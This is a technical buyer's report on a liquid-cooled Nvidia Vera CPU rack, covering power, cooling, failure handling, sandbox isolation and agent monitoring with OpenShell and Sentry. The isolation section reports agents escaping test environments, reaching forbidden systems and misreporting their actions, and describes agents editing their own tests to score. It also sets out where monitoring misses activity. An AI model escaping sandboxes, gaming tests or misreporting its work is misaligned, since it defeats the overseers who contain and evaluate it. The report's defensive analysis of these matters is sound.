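Nvidia puts memory power at less than 30 watts per processor but does not specify whether the 250 to 450 watts include it. The cautious reading is that they don't, which adds as much as 7.7 kilowatts for the rack. The other additions in the table are assumptions: 150 watts for each of 64 network cards, 2 kilowatts for each of the four switch trays, and 10% on top for converting power inside the rack.

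| Part of the rack | Processors at 250 W | Processors at 450 W |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 64 kW | 115 kW |
| Memory, if outside the processor figure | 8 kW | 8 kW |
| Network cards (assumed) | 10 kW | 10 kW |
| Switches (assumed) | 8 kW | 8 kW |
| Conversion losses (assumed) | 9 kW | 14 kW |
| Total | about 98 kW | about 155 kW |

The assumed rows add up to about 32 kilowatts at the high setting. If they were all off by 50% in the same direction, the overall total would change by only about 10%.

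Sites prepared for Nvidia's GPU racks have more margin. The CPU rack belongs to a family that Nvidia designed to fit within the same power, cooling and weight limits as the NVL72. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling for 227 kilowatts per NVL72 rack. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, a guide to laying out whole campuses, allows 330 kilowatts. Both figures are well above 155 kilowatts, so a position prepared for an NVL72 should be able to take a Vera rack.

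The circuits and pumps have to handle peak power, not just the usually lower average, and a reinforcement learning batch can reach that peak within seconds of starting. Nvidia's racks contain capacitors that smooth out sudden jumps in power. In the NVL72, these store 400 joules per GPU, or 28.8 kilojoules in total, which would cover a jump of 50 kilowatts for a little over half a second. Nvidia gives no figure for the CPU rack, but capacitors of that size would soften the start of a batch and could not supply the extra power for all of it.

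Where electricity is scarce, the lower power setting is worth considering. One megawatt supports six racks at 155 kilowatts or ten at 98. The ten racks do more total work if each runs at more than 60% of full speed, which is likely because processors near their maximum power tend to lose a smaller share of speed than of power when the limit is lowered. However, ten racks cost more to buy than six, and each command takes longer. Nvidia offers a similar approach for GPUs, called DSX MaxLPS, which it says allows up to 40% more GPUs on the same amount of power.

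### From the chip to the outside air

Supermicro's DLC-2 equipment carries heat all the way from the processors to the outside of the building. Coolant flows through channels in a copper cold plate on each processor module. Hoses and pipes in the tray carry the warmed coolant to a manifold, a vertical pipe at the back of the rack with a connection for each tray. The coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger.

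In the heat exchanger, the coolant and the building's water flow on opposite sides of thin metal walls. Heat crosses the walls, but the liquids never mix, so the building can use ordinary treated water while a much cleaner coolant runs through the narrow channels in the cold plates. The cooled coolant returns to the rack, and the building's water carries the heat to a cooling tower outside.

The coolant is water with 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze that also slows the growth of bacteria. Nvidia expects such a mixture to last up to ten years in a closed loop with little maintenance. Supermicro sells its own version, PG25-A, and advertises its high electrical impedance, meaning it conducts electricity poorly. That should limit damage if it drips onto a circuit board.

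Building water must be cooler than the coolant leaving the CDU to absorb its heat. Nvidia designed these racks to accept coolant at up to 45°C, and its example layout supplies the CDUs with building water at 41°C, four degrees cooler. *Complete and Integrated Liquid-Cooling Solutions*, a datasheet for an older Supermicro CDU, lists support for building water at up to 45°C. With water that warm, the coolant leaving the CDU would exceed the rack's limit.

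Water at 41°C is warmer than the outside air in most places for most of the year, so a site can often use dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, and run its chillers much less. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, points out that this also saves a great deal of water. Cooling towers work by evaporation, and removing all the heat from a 155-kilowatt rack this way would use about 5,500 liters a day. Supermicro's catalogue includes cooling towers, while Nvidia's campus design uses dry coolers, so a buyer in a dry region should ask Supermicro to quote for both.

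### How much coolant the rack needs

The flow follows from a short formula:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

The coolant's specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree, is about 3.9 kilojoules. If the coolant warms by 10 degrees, from 45°C to 55°C, removing the processors' 115 kilowatts takes 115 ÷ (3.9 × 10) = 2.95 kilograms per second. A liter of the coolant weighs slightly more than a kilogram, so this is about 175 liters per minute. Removing the full estimate of 155 kilowatts takes about 235 liters per minute.

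Nvidia's campus guide specifies at least 1.5 liters per minute for each kilowatt, or 173 liters per minute for 115 kilowatts, so Nvidia must also have assumed a rise of about 10 degrees. A smaller flow would still carry the heat away, but the coolant would get hotter. Halving the flow would double the rise to 20 degrees, and the coolant would be at 65°C when it reached the last components along its path.

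Supermicro's largest coolant distribution unit for this equipment handles up to 1.8 megawatts. It could serve 15 Vera racks if only processor heat is counted, or 11 at 155 kilowatts per rack. In either case, its pumps would also have to deliver about 2,600 liters per minute. The 1.8-megawatt rating holds only for particular water temperatures, which Supermicro should state in its proposal.

A buyer with one or two racks needs much less than 1.8 megawatts. The older CDU in the datasheet fits inside a rack but handles only 100 kilowatts, too little for a Vera rack at full power. Supermicro was still developing in-rack units for its Vera Rubin racks in June.

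For buildings without cooling water, Supermicro (2026) announced liquid-to-air units in its June plans for NVL72 data centers, including one rated at 200 kilowatts. These units use a radiator to pass the coolant's heat to the room's air. Based on its rating, the 200-kilowatt unit could cool a Vera rack, but the building's air conditioning would then have to remove all 155 kilowatts of heat. Supermicro described the units as support for the NVL72, so a buyer should confirm that they also work with the Vera rack.

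### Why air is not enough

By the same formula, removing 115 kilowatts with air that warms by 15 degrees takes about 6.4 cubic meters of air per second. The front of the rack is roughly one square meter, so the air would have to move at more than six meters per second even if nothing blocked it. Eight processors and their memory fill most of each tray, so the air would have to move much faster through the gaps. The fans would be loud and use a lot of electricity, since the power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of the air speed.

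The thin trays also have little room for the heat sinks that air cooling requires. Air absorbs heat slowly, so the heat sinks need tall metal fins with a large surface. A cold plate can be thin because liquid absorbs heat much better. Removing the same heat with the same temperature rise takes more than 3,000 times as much air as liquid by volume. Supermicro's air-cooled racks hold 64 Vera processors, which together give off at most 29 kilowatts of heat.

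### What "100% liquid-cooled" covers

Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* defines the phrase for its Rubin generation of equipment to mean that liquid cools every chip and networking component and the system has no fans. In earlier liquid-cooled servers, cold plates covered the processors while fans cooled the memory and network cards.

The liquid-cooled rack still warms the room. Its coolant, at 45°C to 55°C, is far warmer than the surrounding air, so pipes, trays and cables all release some heat. Supermicro advertises a heat capture of "98+%" for its NVL8, a related GPU server, and "near-total" capture for the CPU rack. If 2% escapes, a 155-kilowatt Vera rack releases about 3 kilowatts of heat into the room, as much as two small electric heaters. Supermicro's claim that the design eliminates the overhead of chilled air "entirely" is a little too strong.

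Ordinary air conditioning can easily handle 3 kilowatts from one rack, but larger installations need more planning. Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, warns in *Optimizing AI Infrastructure* (2026) that liquid-cooled sites still need air cooling, and Nvidia's campus design includes air handlers for the remaining equipment.

### Placing the rack beside NVL72 racks

Supermicro's optional combined layout connects Vera and NVL72 racks through one Ethernet network and cools them with shared, redundant coolant distribution units (CDUs). The press release, as published by Hartware, also lists rear-door heat exchangers and hot-aisle containment. Both handle warm air, so it seems odd to list them for racks without fans.

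A rear-door heat exchanger is a radiator that replaces the back door of a rack and cools the air passing through it. Hot-aisle containment encloses the aisle behind the racks with panels and doors to keep warm air from drifting back to the front. Neither does much for a fanless rack, but both are useful for the other equipment in a complete installation. Supermicro's standard unit of 16 NVL72 racks comes with six networking racks and six storage racks, and networking and storage machines commonly have fans.

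The heat that escapes from the liquid-cooled racks also adds up. Sixteen NVL72 racks at 227 kilowatts each and five Vera racks at 155 kilowatts each would produce 4.4 megawatts of heat. If 2% of that reaches the air, the room has to remove 88 kilowatts, about as much as three full racks of air-cooled Vera servers produce. Supermicro describes the rear doors as a supplement for places with higher ambient temperatures, so a well-cooled hall may not need them.

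Five Vera racks for 16 GPU racks is close to the starting ratio of one for every three or four. Supermicro's standard unit has four CDUs, each able to remove up to 1.8 megawatts of heat. Three can remove 5.4 megawatts, so the unit could cool the five Vera racks and still have a spare CDU. Electricity is more limited, because Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to the whole unit and the extra racks would leave about 0.6 megawatts for the 12 networking and storage racks and everything else. An operator who adds CPU racks to an existing plan should recalculate the electricity supply before the cooling, or run the Vera processors at a lower power setting.

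### Choosing between AC and 800 volts

Customers can power the rack in two ways. The first uses conventional alternating current (AC) from the building's supply, which passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a large central battery system that takes over when the grid fails. Power shelves in the rack then convert the AC to direct current (DC) at about 50 volts, and a thick metal busbar carries it to the trays.

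The alternative is a "sidecar", a power rack that stands beside the compute racks and converts AC to 800-volt DC. Battery backup units on the DC side replace the central UPS. Converters step the voltage down for the trays.

A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the cables can be much thinner. Delivering 150 kilowatts takes 3,000 amps at 50 volts but fewer than 190 at 800 volts. The Vera rack does not need 800 volts, because Nvidia's liquid-cooled busbars carry up to 5,000 amps, or about 250 kilowatts at 50 volts. Nvidia promotes 800-volt data centers mainly for Kyber, a later and denser GPU rack. The technology is also young. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reported a demonstration at Nvidia's own laboratory in July.

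Supermicro claims the sidecar frees floor space, can make power conversion more efficient, and lowers purchase and running costs, but it gives no figures for these claims.

The efficiency claim is plausible because a conventional UPS usually converts AC to DC for its batteries and back to AC for the building, and the rack then converts it to DC again. Batteries on the DC side avoid the conversion back to AC. Suppose the UPS is 96% efficient and the rack's power supplies are 97% efficient, which gives a combined efficiency of 93%. If the sidecar and the step-down converters are each 98% efficient, the combined efficiency is 96%. A rack whose trays use 150 kilowatts would then save about 5 kilowatts, or 43,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $4,300 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

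This saving is small next to the likely price of 256 server processors. Many UPS systems also have an economy mode that sends grid power almost straight through at about 99% efficiency, which would eliminate the saving in this example by making the conventional chain as efficient as the sidecar.

The sidecar can save space in the electrical room, where a central UPS normally stands, but it takes up a rack position in the data hall, where space is often more valuable. This could still be worthwhile if one sidecar serves several compute racks, but a sidecar for a single Vera rack would double the rack's footprint.

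The case for 800 volts is therefore strongest at a new site that also plans to install Kyber racks, and weak in a building that already has a UPS with spare capacity. Supermicro's June plans also list battery units alongside ordinary rack power shelves, so a buyer who wants the batteries but not 800 volts may want to ask whether the AC version can include them.

### What the batteries have to keep running

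Batteries that power only the processors give little protection, because a liquid-cooled chip heats up quickly when the coolant stops. A 450-watt processor would warm a cold plate with half a kilogram of copper and 50 milliliters of coolant by more than one degree per second. The processor would slow down and then switch off long before a generator started. ICT Today (2025), a trade magazine, recommends dual pumps and automatic switchover for this reason. The CDU's pumps also need battery power, which a sidecar does not necessarily provide.

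Heat rejection outside can stop for longer. If the pumps keep running and the loop holds 500 liters per rack, a 155-kilowatt load warms the coolant by almost 5°C per minute. Nvidia's campus design allows for such a pause on the GPU side. That part of the cooling plant has no UPS and relies on the heat capacity of the water until the generators start. Coolant that enters at 45°C leaves less time than coolant that enters at 35°C.

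How long the batteries should last depends on what the operator wants to save. Running one rack for five minutes takes about 13 kilowatt-hours. If the rack holds 50,000 sandboxes that each use 0.25 GB of memory, the total is 12.5 TB, which storage that accepts 100 GB per second could save in about two minutes. Saving a full 200 TB at that rate would take more than half an hour. The storage and the network connecting it to the rack would also need backup power.

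Some operators can do without backup batteries. If the GPU racks have no backup power, the agents stop when the grid fails, and keeping their sandboxes running for a few more minutes helps only if the software can save them. A training job that can repeat lost attempts may not justify batteries.

### Preparing the site

Supermicro's survey team checks the loading dock, the hall's dimensions, the floor's load rating, and the existing power and cooling. A buyer can check much of this before asking for a quote.

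Weight can rule out a room early. Nvidia gives about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg) for an NVL72. It has not published a weight for the CPU rack, but the same figure is a sensible placeholder because the two racks share a frame and are built similarly. If the frame is two feet wide and four feet deep, the load is about 500 pounds per square foot. ASHRAE reports that builders are moving toward reinforced concrete slabs laid directly on the ground because of racks this heavy. The route from the loading dock, including any elevator, also has to bear the rack's weight, and the floor has to support the CDU and a sidecar full of batteries.

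Planners need to know the water supply's highest temperature on the hottest day, its flow rate, and its available pressure. A building that already cools other equipment may supply water at 20°C. The rack can use this water, but it also tolerates warmer water, so a separate warm loop would let the operator run the chillers less. Particles can clog the channels of a cold plate, so installers should flush new pipes and filter the water before connecting the rack.

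Installing at least one spare CDU is standard practice, and Nvidia's campus guide requires it. Datacenter Forum published a more cautious design for 130-kilowatt racks, with eight 750-kilowatt CDUs for 32 racks, including two spares. It also doubles the manifolds in each rack and adds valves that can automatically isolate a section. The CDUs should not all depend on a single pipe or electrical circuit, because one fault could then stop the spare along with the rest.

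In rented space, the data center operator and the tenant need to divide responsibility for the liquid connections. Equinix, which operates data centers for other companies, suggests in *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) that the operator's duty could end at the quick-disconnect coupling between the building's hose and the rack's manifold. The tenant would then have to detect and repair leaks inside the rack. The contract should also settle who pays if the tenant's coolant damages the operator's equipment.

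ASUS, a rival server manufacturer, also lists generator readiness, clearance for servicing and room for expansion. Clearance is easy to overlook, but a badly placed CDU or containment door can stop technicians from pulling out trays at the front or reaching the manifold at the back.

### How failures show themselves

A burst hose is obvious, but most cooling faults develop slowly and appear first as small changes in temperature, flow or speed.

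| What the operator notices | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One tray runs hotter than its neighbors | A clogged cold plate or a coupling that is not fully open |
| Coolant reaches every rack too warm | Warm building water or a dirty heat exchanger in the CDU |
| Coolant arrives at the right temperature but leaves too warm | Low flow, often from a failing pump or air in the loop |
| Pressure or the level in the reservoir drops over days | A small leak |
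| Processors slow down at normal temperatures | A power limit or a failed power supply |

Operators can also use the flow formula to check how much of the rack's heat the coolant is removing. If the rack draws 150 kilowatts but the flow and temperature rise account for only 120, either a sensor is wrong or the other 30 kilowatts are going into the room.

The Open Compute Project, through which companies share data center designs, distinguishes direct from indirect leak detection. A direct sensor, such as a cable under the pipes, reacts when liquid touches it. Indirect detection relies on a drop in pressure, flow or reservoir level. Pressure readings can reveal leaks where there is no cable, but they miss drips too small to affect the pressure, which a cable can locate. Nvidia's racks have trays to contain leaks, and a sensor in each tray would detect a drip early.

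Automatically closing a valve stops a leak but also cuts off the coolant, so the software has to shut down the affected servers within seconds. If one drop of condensation can trigger the same response, false alarms may do more harm than leaks. Many operators would want two sensors to detect a leak before a whole rack shuts down.

A cooling fault may slow agents down before it triggers an alarm. An overheating processor runs more slowly but keeps working, so its sandboxes stay up while their commands take longer. In reinforcement learning, more attempts then exceed their time limits. If timeouts are concentrated in one tray or rack, an operator should check its temperatures before investigating the model or the task.

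### Losing a tray, a rack or a CDU

If a tray fails, the rack loses up to eight processors, or 3% of its total. Eight processors have 704 cores and can run about as many sandboxes, by Supermicro's rating. The other trays can usually take over the work.

A rack failure stops up to 22,500 sandboxes, or several times that if the operator has overcommitted the rack. The sandboxes lose everything in memory and any files on local disks. The conversations with the model normally survive because other machines store them. An agent can continue if the software has saved copies of its files; otherwise it has to start again. A sandbox halfway through a 17-minute task, the typical length at DeepSeek, loses eight or nine minutes of work. Across 22,500 sandboxes, that is more than 3,000 hours of sandbox time.

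Restarting the sandboxes elsewhere requires free capacity. If there are two racks, each can be only half full so that either can take over the other's load. With four, each can be three-quarters full, but after one fails the remaining three would have no spare capacity for bursts. At DeepSeek's average rate of 35 new sandboxes per second, replacing 22,500 would take about 11 minutes.

A CDU without a spare is a bigger danger than any single rack. If one CDU cools 11 Vera racks, its failure stops almost 250,000 sandboxes within about a minute, and the racks meant to take over may be among those that overheat. Splitting the racks between two cooling loops and two power feeds, each with its own spare equipment, keeps half of them running if one loop or feed fails.

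## Isolating and monitoring thousands of agents

A hardware fault can stop thousands of agents at once, but a single agent that escapes its sandbox can also do widespread damage. Supermicro rates each Vera server for 176 sandboxes, all running commands that nobody has reviewed. An agent that gains control of the server's operating system could read or destroy the work in every other sandbox there.

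In a September post on agent security, Nvidia (2026) cites recent reports from several leading AI developers that their agents broke out of test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits. Some of the agents also misreported what they had done. Nvidia argues that security controls must therefore be independent of the agent. The company sells such controls, but web browsers have long followed the same principle by running each page's code in its own sandbox.

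### What has to stay apart

On a shared server, one customer's agent must not be able to reach another customer's code, data or passwords. Agents within a single company also need to be isolated from each other, because an agent working on payroll has access to files that an agent fixing a website should not see. No agent must be able to reach the host software, which controls every sandbox on the server and often holds the keys to shared storage.

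Network access requires finer control. Most agents have to download packages or call outside services, but unrestricted access would also let them reach internal databases or send private data elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, developers also have to protect the tests that score each attempt. An agent that can edit its tests can earn a high score without doing the task, and training would then reinforce that behavior.

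The simplest way to separate customers is to give each one its own servers, since the rack contains 128. A breach on one server would then expose only one customer's work. But this would waste capacity, because a customer with 20 sandboxes would occupy a server with room for 176.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes that Linux gives a separate view of files, processes and network connections. It starts in a fraction of a second and needs only a few extra megabytes of memory. But all containers on a server share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so one serious flaw in it can expose all of them.

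gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. When a program asks to open a file or start a process, gVisor intercepts the request and handles as much of it as it can. It passes only a restricted set of requests to the host's kernel, which leaves fewer flaws within an agent's reach. Programs that make many such requests run more slowly, so package installation suffers more than pure calculation. Some software does not run at all, because gVisor reproduces most of Linux but not all of it.

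A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware separates its memory from the host's. An agent that takes over this kernel still controls only one virtual machine. To affect the others, it would also have to exploit a flaw in the processor or in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Amazon's Firecracker keeps the hypervisor small by leaving out most of the emulated devices that virtual machines normally have. Amazon specifies a start time of at most 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of at most 5 MB for a minimal machine. The 5 MB excludes the machine's own kernel and helper programs, which commonly need tens of megabytes more.

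The memory figures in the table are assumptions for planning, because the real overhead depends on the configuration.

| Method | What sandboxes share | Start time before loading files | Assumed overhead per sandbox | Overhead for 22,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's entire kernel | Well under a second | 5 MB | 0.11 TB |
| gVisor | A restricted part of the host's kernel | Well under a second | 30 MB | 0.68 TB |
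| Firecracker | The hypervisor | About 125 ms | 100 MB | 2.25 TB |

Even 2.25 TB is about 1% of the recommended 200 TB of memory, so at one sandbox per core, memory overhead is no reason to avoid virtual machines. The overhead matters more when a rack runs more sandboxes. At DeepSeek's density of about 280,000 sandboxes per rack, 100 MB of overhead for each would take 28 TB, or 14% of the memory.

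The larger overhead is processor time. In DeepInfra's test, each step of an agent's work took twice as long on Vera in a microVM as in an ordinary container. Suppose a sandbox works for 25 seconds and waits for 75, a duty cycle of 25%. If a microVM doubles the processor time and the waits stay the same, the sandbox works for 50 seconds out of 125, and the duty cycle rises to 40%. At 75% utilization, the rack's cores would then support 42,240 sandboxes instead of 67,584, and each task would take 25% longer.

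Start times are unlikely to determine which isolation method to choose, because loading files often takes longer, though launching many virtual machines at once did limit DeepInfra. Daytona had fast start times on Vera, but Coutand does not say which isolation method it used, so those times do not help compare the methods.

An operator who runs code for outside customers on shared servers should plan for virtual machines. Containers may be enough for a company training its own model on public code, if the servers hold nothing else of value and have little network access.

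### How OpenShell limits an agent

Sandboxes can keep agents apart, but agents also need limits on which websites they may visit and which accounts they may use. OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source software for running agents, runs on the Vera processors and enforces these limits by granting each agent only the access that a written policy allows.

In an October post, Nvidia (2026) describes its four components. The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies. The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts the files and processes it can use. A supervisor runs outside the sandbox, checks outgoing requests against the policy, and controls access to passwords and keys. A policy prover uses formal verification to check that a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the organization.

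Suppose an agent has to repair a program and save the result to a code repository. Its policy could let it read the project's files, download packages from one approved site and write to that one repository. When the agent submits the repaired code, the supervisor checks the policy and allows the request. It blocks writes to any other repository, whatever justification the model generates. The agent never sees the real credentials, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, and the software logs every decision to allow or deny a request.

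OpenShell applies fixed rules, so an agent cannot bypass them through persuasion. But they don't block harmful actions that the policy permits, so the agent in the example could still save bad code to the approved repository. The policy prover can confirm that a policy stays below the ceiling, but it cannot check whether the ceiling is sensible.

Narrow policies also take work to write and maintain, especially if agents do many kinds of task. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) praises the architecture's use of familiar components but says its cost and management effort currently look substantial.

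OpenShell users can still choose between containers and virtual machines, since Nvidia's documentation lists isolation backends among the parts that users can extend. OpenShell runs on the host's CPU, so it also uses some of the rack's processor time. Supermicro promises in its release, as published by Hartware, that OpenShell and Sentry together provide oversight without using the host's CPU, but that cannot be literally true of OpenShell. If OpenShell used 1% of a core for each sandbox, 22,500 sandboxes would take up 225 cores.

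### How Sentry watches from the network card

Sentry runs on the BlueField-4 DPUs, so a rack with simpler network cards cannot use it. According to Nvidia's October post on Sentry (2026), the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model. The results of an agent's commands pass through the DPU to the GPU racks, and the model's next tool call comes back through it.

Sentry's DOCA Tower proxy decrypts this traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Specialized AI models can also classify the messages to detect when an agent drifts from its task. Another part of Sentry, DOCA Argus, inspects the server's memory to see what the agent's programs are doing. If an agent exceeds its limits, Sentry can quarantine it, which Supermicro says takes milliseconds.

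Argus leaves the host's Vera cores free for agents because it uses direct memory access, a standard feature that lets a card read a computer's memory without the CPU executing any instructions. The card's own cores then turn the raw data into a record of processes, files and connections. The reads use a little memory bandwidth, and the card uses electricity.

Running on separate hardware also makes the monitor harder to disable. Conventional security software runs under the operating system it protects, so an intruder who controls that system can switch the software off or alter its reports. The DPU has its own processor and operating system, and it can block a server's network traffic without relying on the server. Its software can still have flaws, so Nvidia's claim in a post on DPU security that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies it enforces is too absolute. Because the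 card can read the server's memory, operators also have to guard administrative access to it at least as carefully as access to the server.

### What the monitor can observe

Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* lists what Argus can report, including the programs that run, their command-line arguments, the files they open, and their network connections with the amount of data transferred. Argus can also calculate a program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It raises alerts for hidden processes, unusually large transfers and other signs of an intrusion.

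According to an older version of Nvidia's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, Argus extracts information only from the kernel's data structures. It can therefore report that a program opened a customer file, but not what the program did with the contents. Tower can supply some of the missing context from the agent's conversation with the model. Neither can reliably determine intent, since deleting old test files looks much like deleting files that a customer still needs.

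Argus was designed for containers that behave predictably because they start from the same image, which suits a server that runs one AI application all day. Coding agents are less predictable. In Nvidia's example of an agent compiling hello.c, the resulting program was not in the original image, and running such a program triggers a high-severity "Foreign Binary Executed" alert. If 22,500 agents each ran a newly compiled program once a minute, Argus would raise 375 alerts per second. Operators can turn off this type of alert, but they would then lose a useful warning in sandboxes that have no reason to run new programs.

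The guide also lists limits that affect how an operator sets up the rack:

- Argus supports Linux systems, and Nvidia has tested it only with hypervisors based on KVM, the virtualization system built into Linux.
- It works with Kata containers, the type of microVM DeepInfra uses, only if their support for Nvidia DPUs is turned on.
- It reports shell commands only from Bash, though it can still report the processes that other shells start.
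- It has configurable limits on the number of processes, threads and open files it tracks, and a server with hundreds of sandboxes may need higher ones.

The guide does not mention gVisor. Because gVisor keeps its own records of an agent's processes, an operator should test how much detail Argus reports about those processes.

Coverage also depends on how the cards connect to the servers. A DPU can monitor the server it is attached to, but Nvidia's product page suggests 64 cards for the rack's 128 servers. Either each card must cover two servers, or half the servers would have no memory monitoring. Supermicro should confirm which applies before a buyer relies on Sentry.

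WWT, an American technology integrator, points out that all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4. Traffic between two sandboxes on the same server may not reach the card, so the operator also needs OpenShell or Linux network rules to control that traffic.

### How strong the evidence is

The claim that Sentry acts within milliseconds comes from Nvidia and Supermicro, which both sell the equipment. It is plausible for network requests, because the proxy can hold a request while checking it. Memory monitoring is slower because Argus scans at intervals, which the operator sets in milliseconds, seconds or minutes. With one second between scans, a forbidden process would run for about half a second on average before Argus could detect it, even if the quarantine then took only a millisecond. A buyer should ask for the total time from the forbidden action to the quarantine, measured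 on a fully loaded server.

Nvidia also claims that its DPU software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches", but that term is too broad to identify what the software was compared with.

Nvidia says running Sentry on BlueField-4 can increase the number of agents by up to 20%, according to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026). Moving security work off the host could produce that gain if the work previously took one-sixth of the processor's time, equivalent to about 3,750 cores across the rack. An operator who runs only light monitoring today would gain much less.

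According to the AI-generated summary of Nvidia's OpenShell post, the cloud provider CoreWeave measured more than 11,000 concurrent agent environments on a single rack, about half of Supermicro's sandbox rating. The summary does not give the number of processors, so CoreWeave may have used a rack with 128 of them, or a full rack with two cores per environment. It also leaves unclear whether OpenShell and Sentry were running during the test.

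### What the donation of OpenShell changed

On November 10, 2026, Nvidia announced that it was donating OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the nonprofit that also hosts Kubernetes. Barkley (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the organizations building OpenShell into their products will now govern it. The code was already open source, so the main change is that Nvidia can no longer set OpenShell's direction alone, which makes it less risky for buyers to build policies and tools around it. Sentry was not part of the donation and still needs Nvidia's DPUs.

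CNCF (2026) accepted OpenShell at its "Sandbox" level, which is for experimental projects that have not yet been widely tested in production. The label is unrelated to agent sandboxes. OpenShell is also changing quickly. According to Agent Security Index, version 0.1.6 in late October stopped gateways from starting without authentication, and version 0.1.7 a week later changed the audit log format, which breaks some existing setups. Operators should test each update on a few servers before installing it across the rack.

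Even so, OpenShell adoption is growing. Barkley reports that hundreds of organizations have used it, and on December 1 Nvidia named IBM, Databricks, Palantir and Perplexity among its adopters. Nvidia and Google are working to connect OpenShell with Agent Substrate, a Google-led project that suspends idle agents and resumes them when they have work. If that works well on Vera, it could free some of the memory that waiting sandboxes hold.

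### Confidential computing

Sandboxes protect the host from the agent, but a customer may also want to keep its work private from the host. With confidential computing, the processor blocks the server's operating system and administrators from reading the memory of a protected environment. It can also give the customer cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. A hospital, for example, could then run agents on patient records in a rented rack without having to trust the operator with the data.

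Nvidia's datasheet lists confidential computing for both the Vera processor and the full rack, but gives no figure for its effect on speed or the number of sandboxes. Protected environments generally cannot share memory with one another, so an operator may not be able to overcommit the rack as heavily. The feature may also conflict with Sentry, because Argus has to read the server's memory from outside and confidential computing normally blocks that access. A customer who needs both should ask Supermicro to demonstrate them together on one server and show what Argus can still report.

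## Deciding whether this rack is the right purchase

Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia has published a price for the rack, and no customer has announced an order for Supermicro's version. A buyer therefore has to start from the workload and compare the rack with other ways of running it, such as ordinary x86 servers or rented processors.

### Who the rack suits

AI labs that train agents with reinforcement learning have the clearest use for the rack, because their large batches come closest to keeping one core busy per sandbox. They also control their own sandbox images, so they can rebuild them for Arm without involving customers.

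Sandbox providers need to fit many customers' jobs onto each server. Killian explains that Modal's business depends on doing this without letting one customer's work slow down another's. That suits a processor whose advantage grows under load. But a sandbox provider may never buy a rack. Modal uses a pool of 17 clouds, according to the AI engineering podcast Latent Space. In that case, the cloud company buys the hardware and risks having too few customers with software for Arm.

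Operators of NVL72 racks already have liquid cooling and some software for Vera, because each NVL72 contains 36 Vera processors. But one CPU rack can serve several GPU racks, so the owner of a single NVL72 would probably leave most of the CPU rack idle. A few separate Vera servers would suit that owner better.

Supermicro also markets the rack to scientific computing centers, arguing that simulations and agents both need memory bandwidth, fast cores and steady performance under load. That describes many weather and fluid models well, but molecular simulation less well, as the Bristol tests showed. A center should therefore choose based on the programs that use most of its computing time.

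For databases, the main limit is the 3 TB of memory that one server can hold. Some vendors charge for software by the core, so Vera's fewer, faster cores can reduce license costs.

Large software builds are a mixed case. They split easily into separate compilations, so the number of cores matters about as much as their speed. A company that ships x86 programs would also have to cross-compile them on Vera (compile them for a different type of processor) and would still need x86 machines to test them.

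### Who has adopted Vera so far

Nvidia reports that its executive Ian Buck hand-delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle's cloud division and SpaceXAI. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera CPU moves into production for agentic AI workloads* gives a longer list that includes ByteDance, CoreWeave and the New York Stock Exchange, but describes the companies only as exploring Vera or planning to adopt it. heise online adds Meta, Alibaba and Cloudflare.

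Among publicly known Vera deployments, Oracle's is the furthest along. Its cloud customers have been able to rent Vera processors without GPUs since late October (Roach, 2026, *Standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs land in Oracle Cloud's multi-gigawatt deployment*). Modal has one Vera server and plans to add more, but according to EconoTimes, Modal has given no date for offering them to customers.

These announcements show interest in the processor, but none of them involves an order for Supermicro's rack. The NYSE, for instance, is working with HPE. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects $20 billion in CPU revenue this year and thinks it can more than double that next year, but does not break the total down by product.

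An early delivery also doesn't mean that a company has standardized on Vera. OpenAI received one of the first systems, yet it uses AMD's Turin processors to host its own AI chips. Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC 'Turin' CPUs as hosts* that OpenAI's hardware vice president called that choice "pragmatic" and described standalone Vera as "a little bit behind" in maturity. A host processor does a different job from one that runs sandboxes, but both need working firmware, drivers and management tools.

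### The alternatives

The table compares full racks. The power figures cover only the processors.

| Rack | Processors | Cores | Processor power | Cooling | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro Vera rack | 256 | 22,528 | 64–115 kW | Liquid | On request |
| Supermicro air-cooled Vera servers | 64 | 5,632 | 16–29 kW | Air | Confirm with Supermicro |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 160 | 30,720 | Up to 80 kW | Liquid | On sale |
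| Intel Xeon 6780E | 160 | 23,040 | 53 kW | Liquid | On sale |
| Intel Xeon 6, 288 cores | 160 | 46,080 | Up to 80 kW | Liquid | Selected customers |
| Supermicro Arm AGI rack | 336 | 45,696 | About 101 kW | Liquid | Planned |

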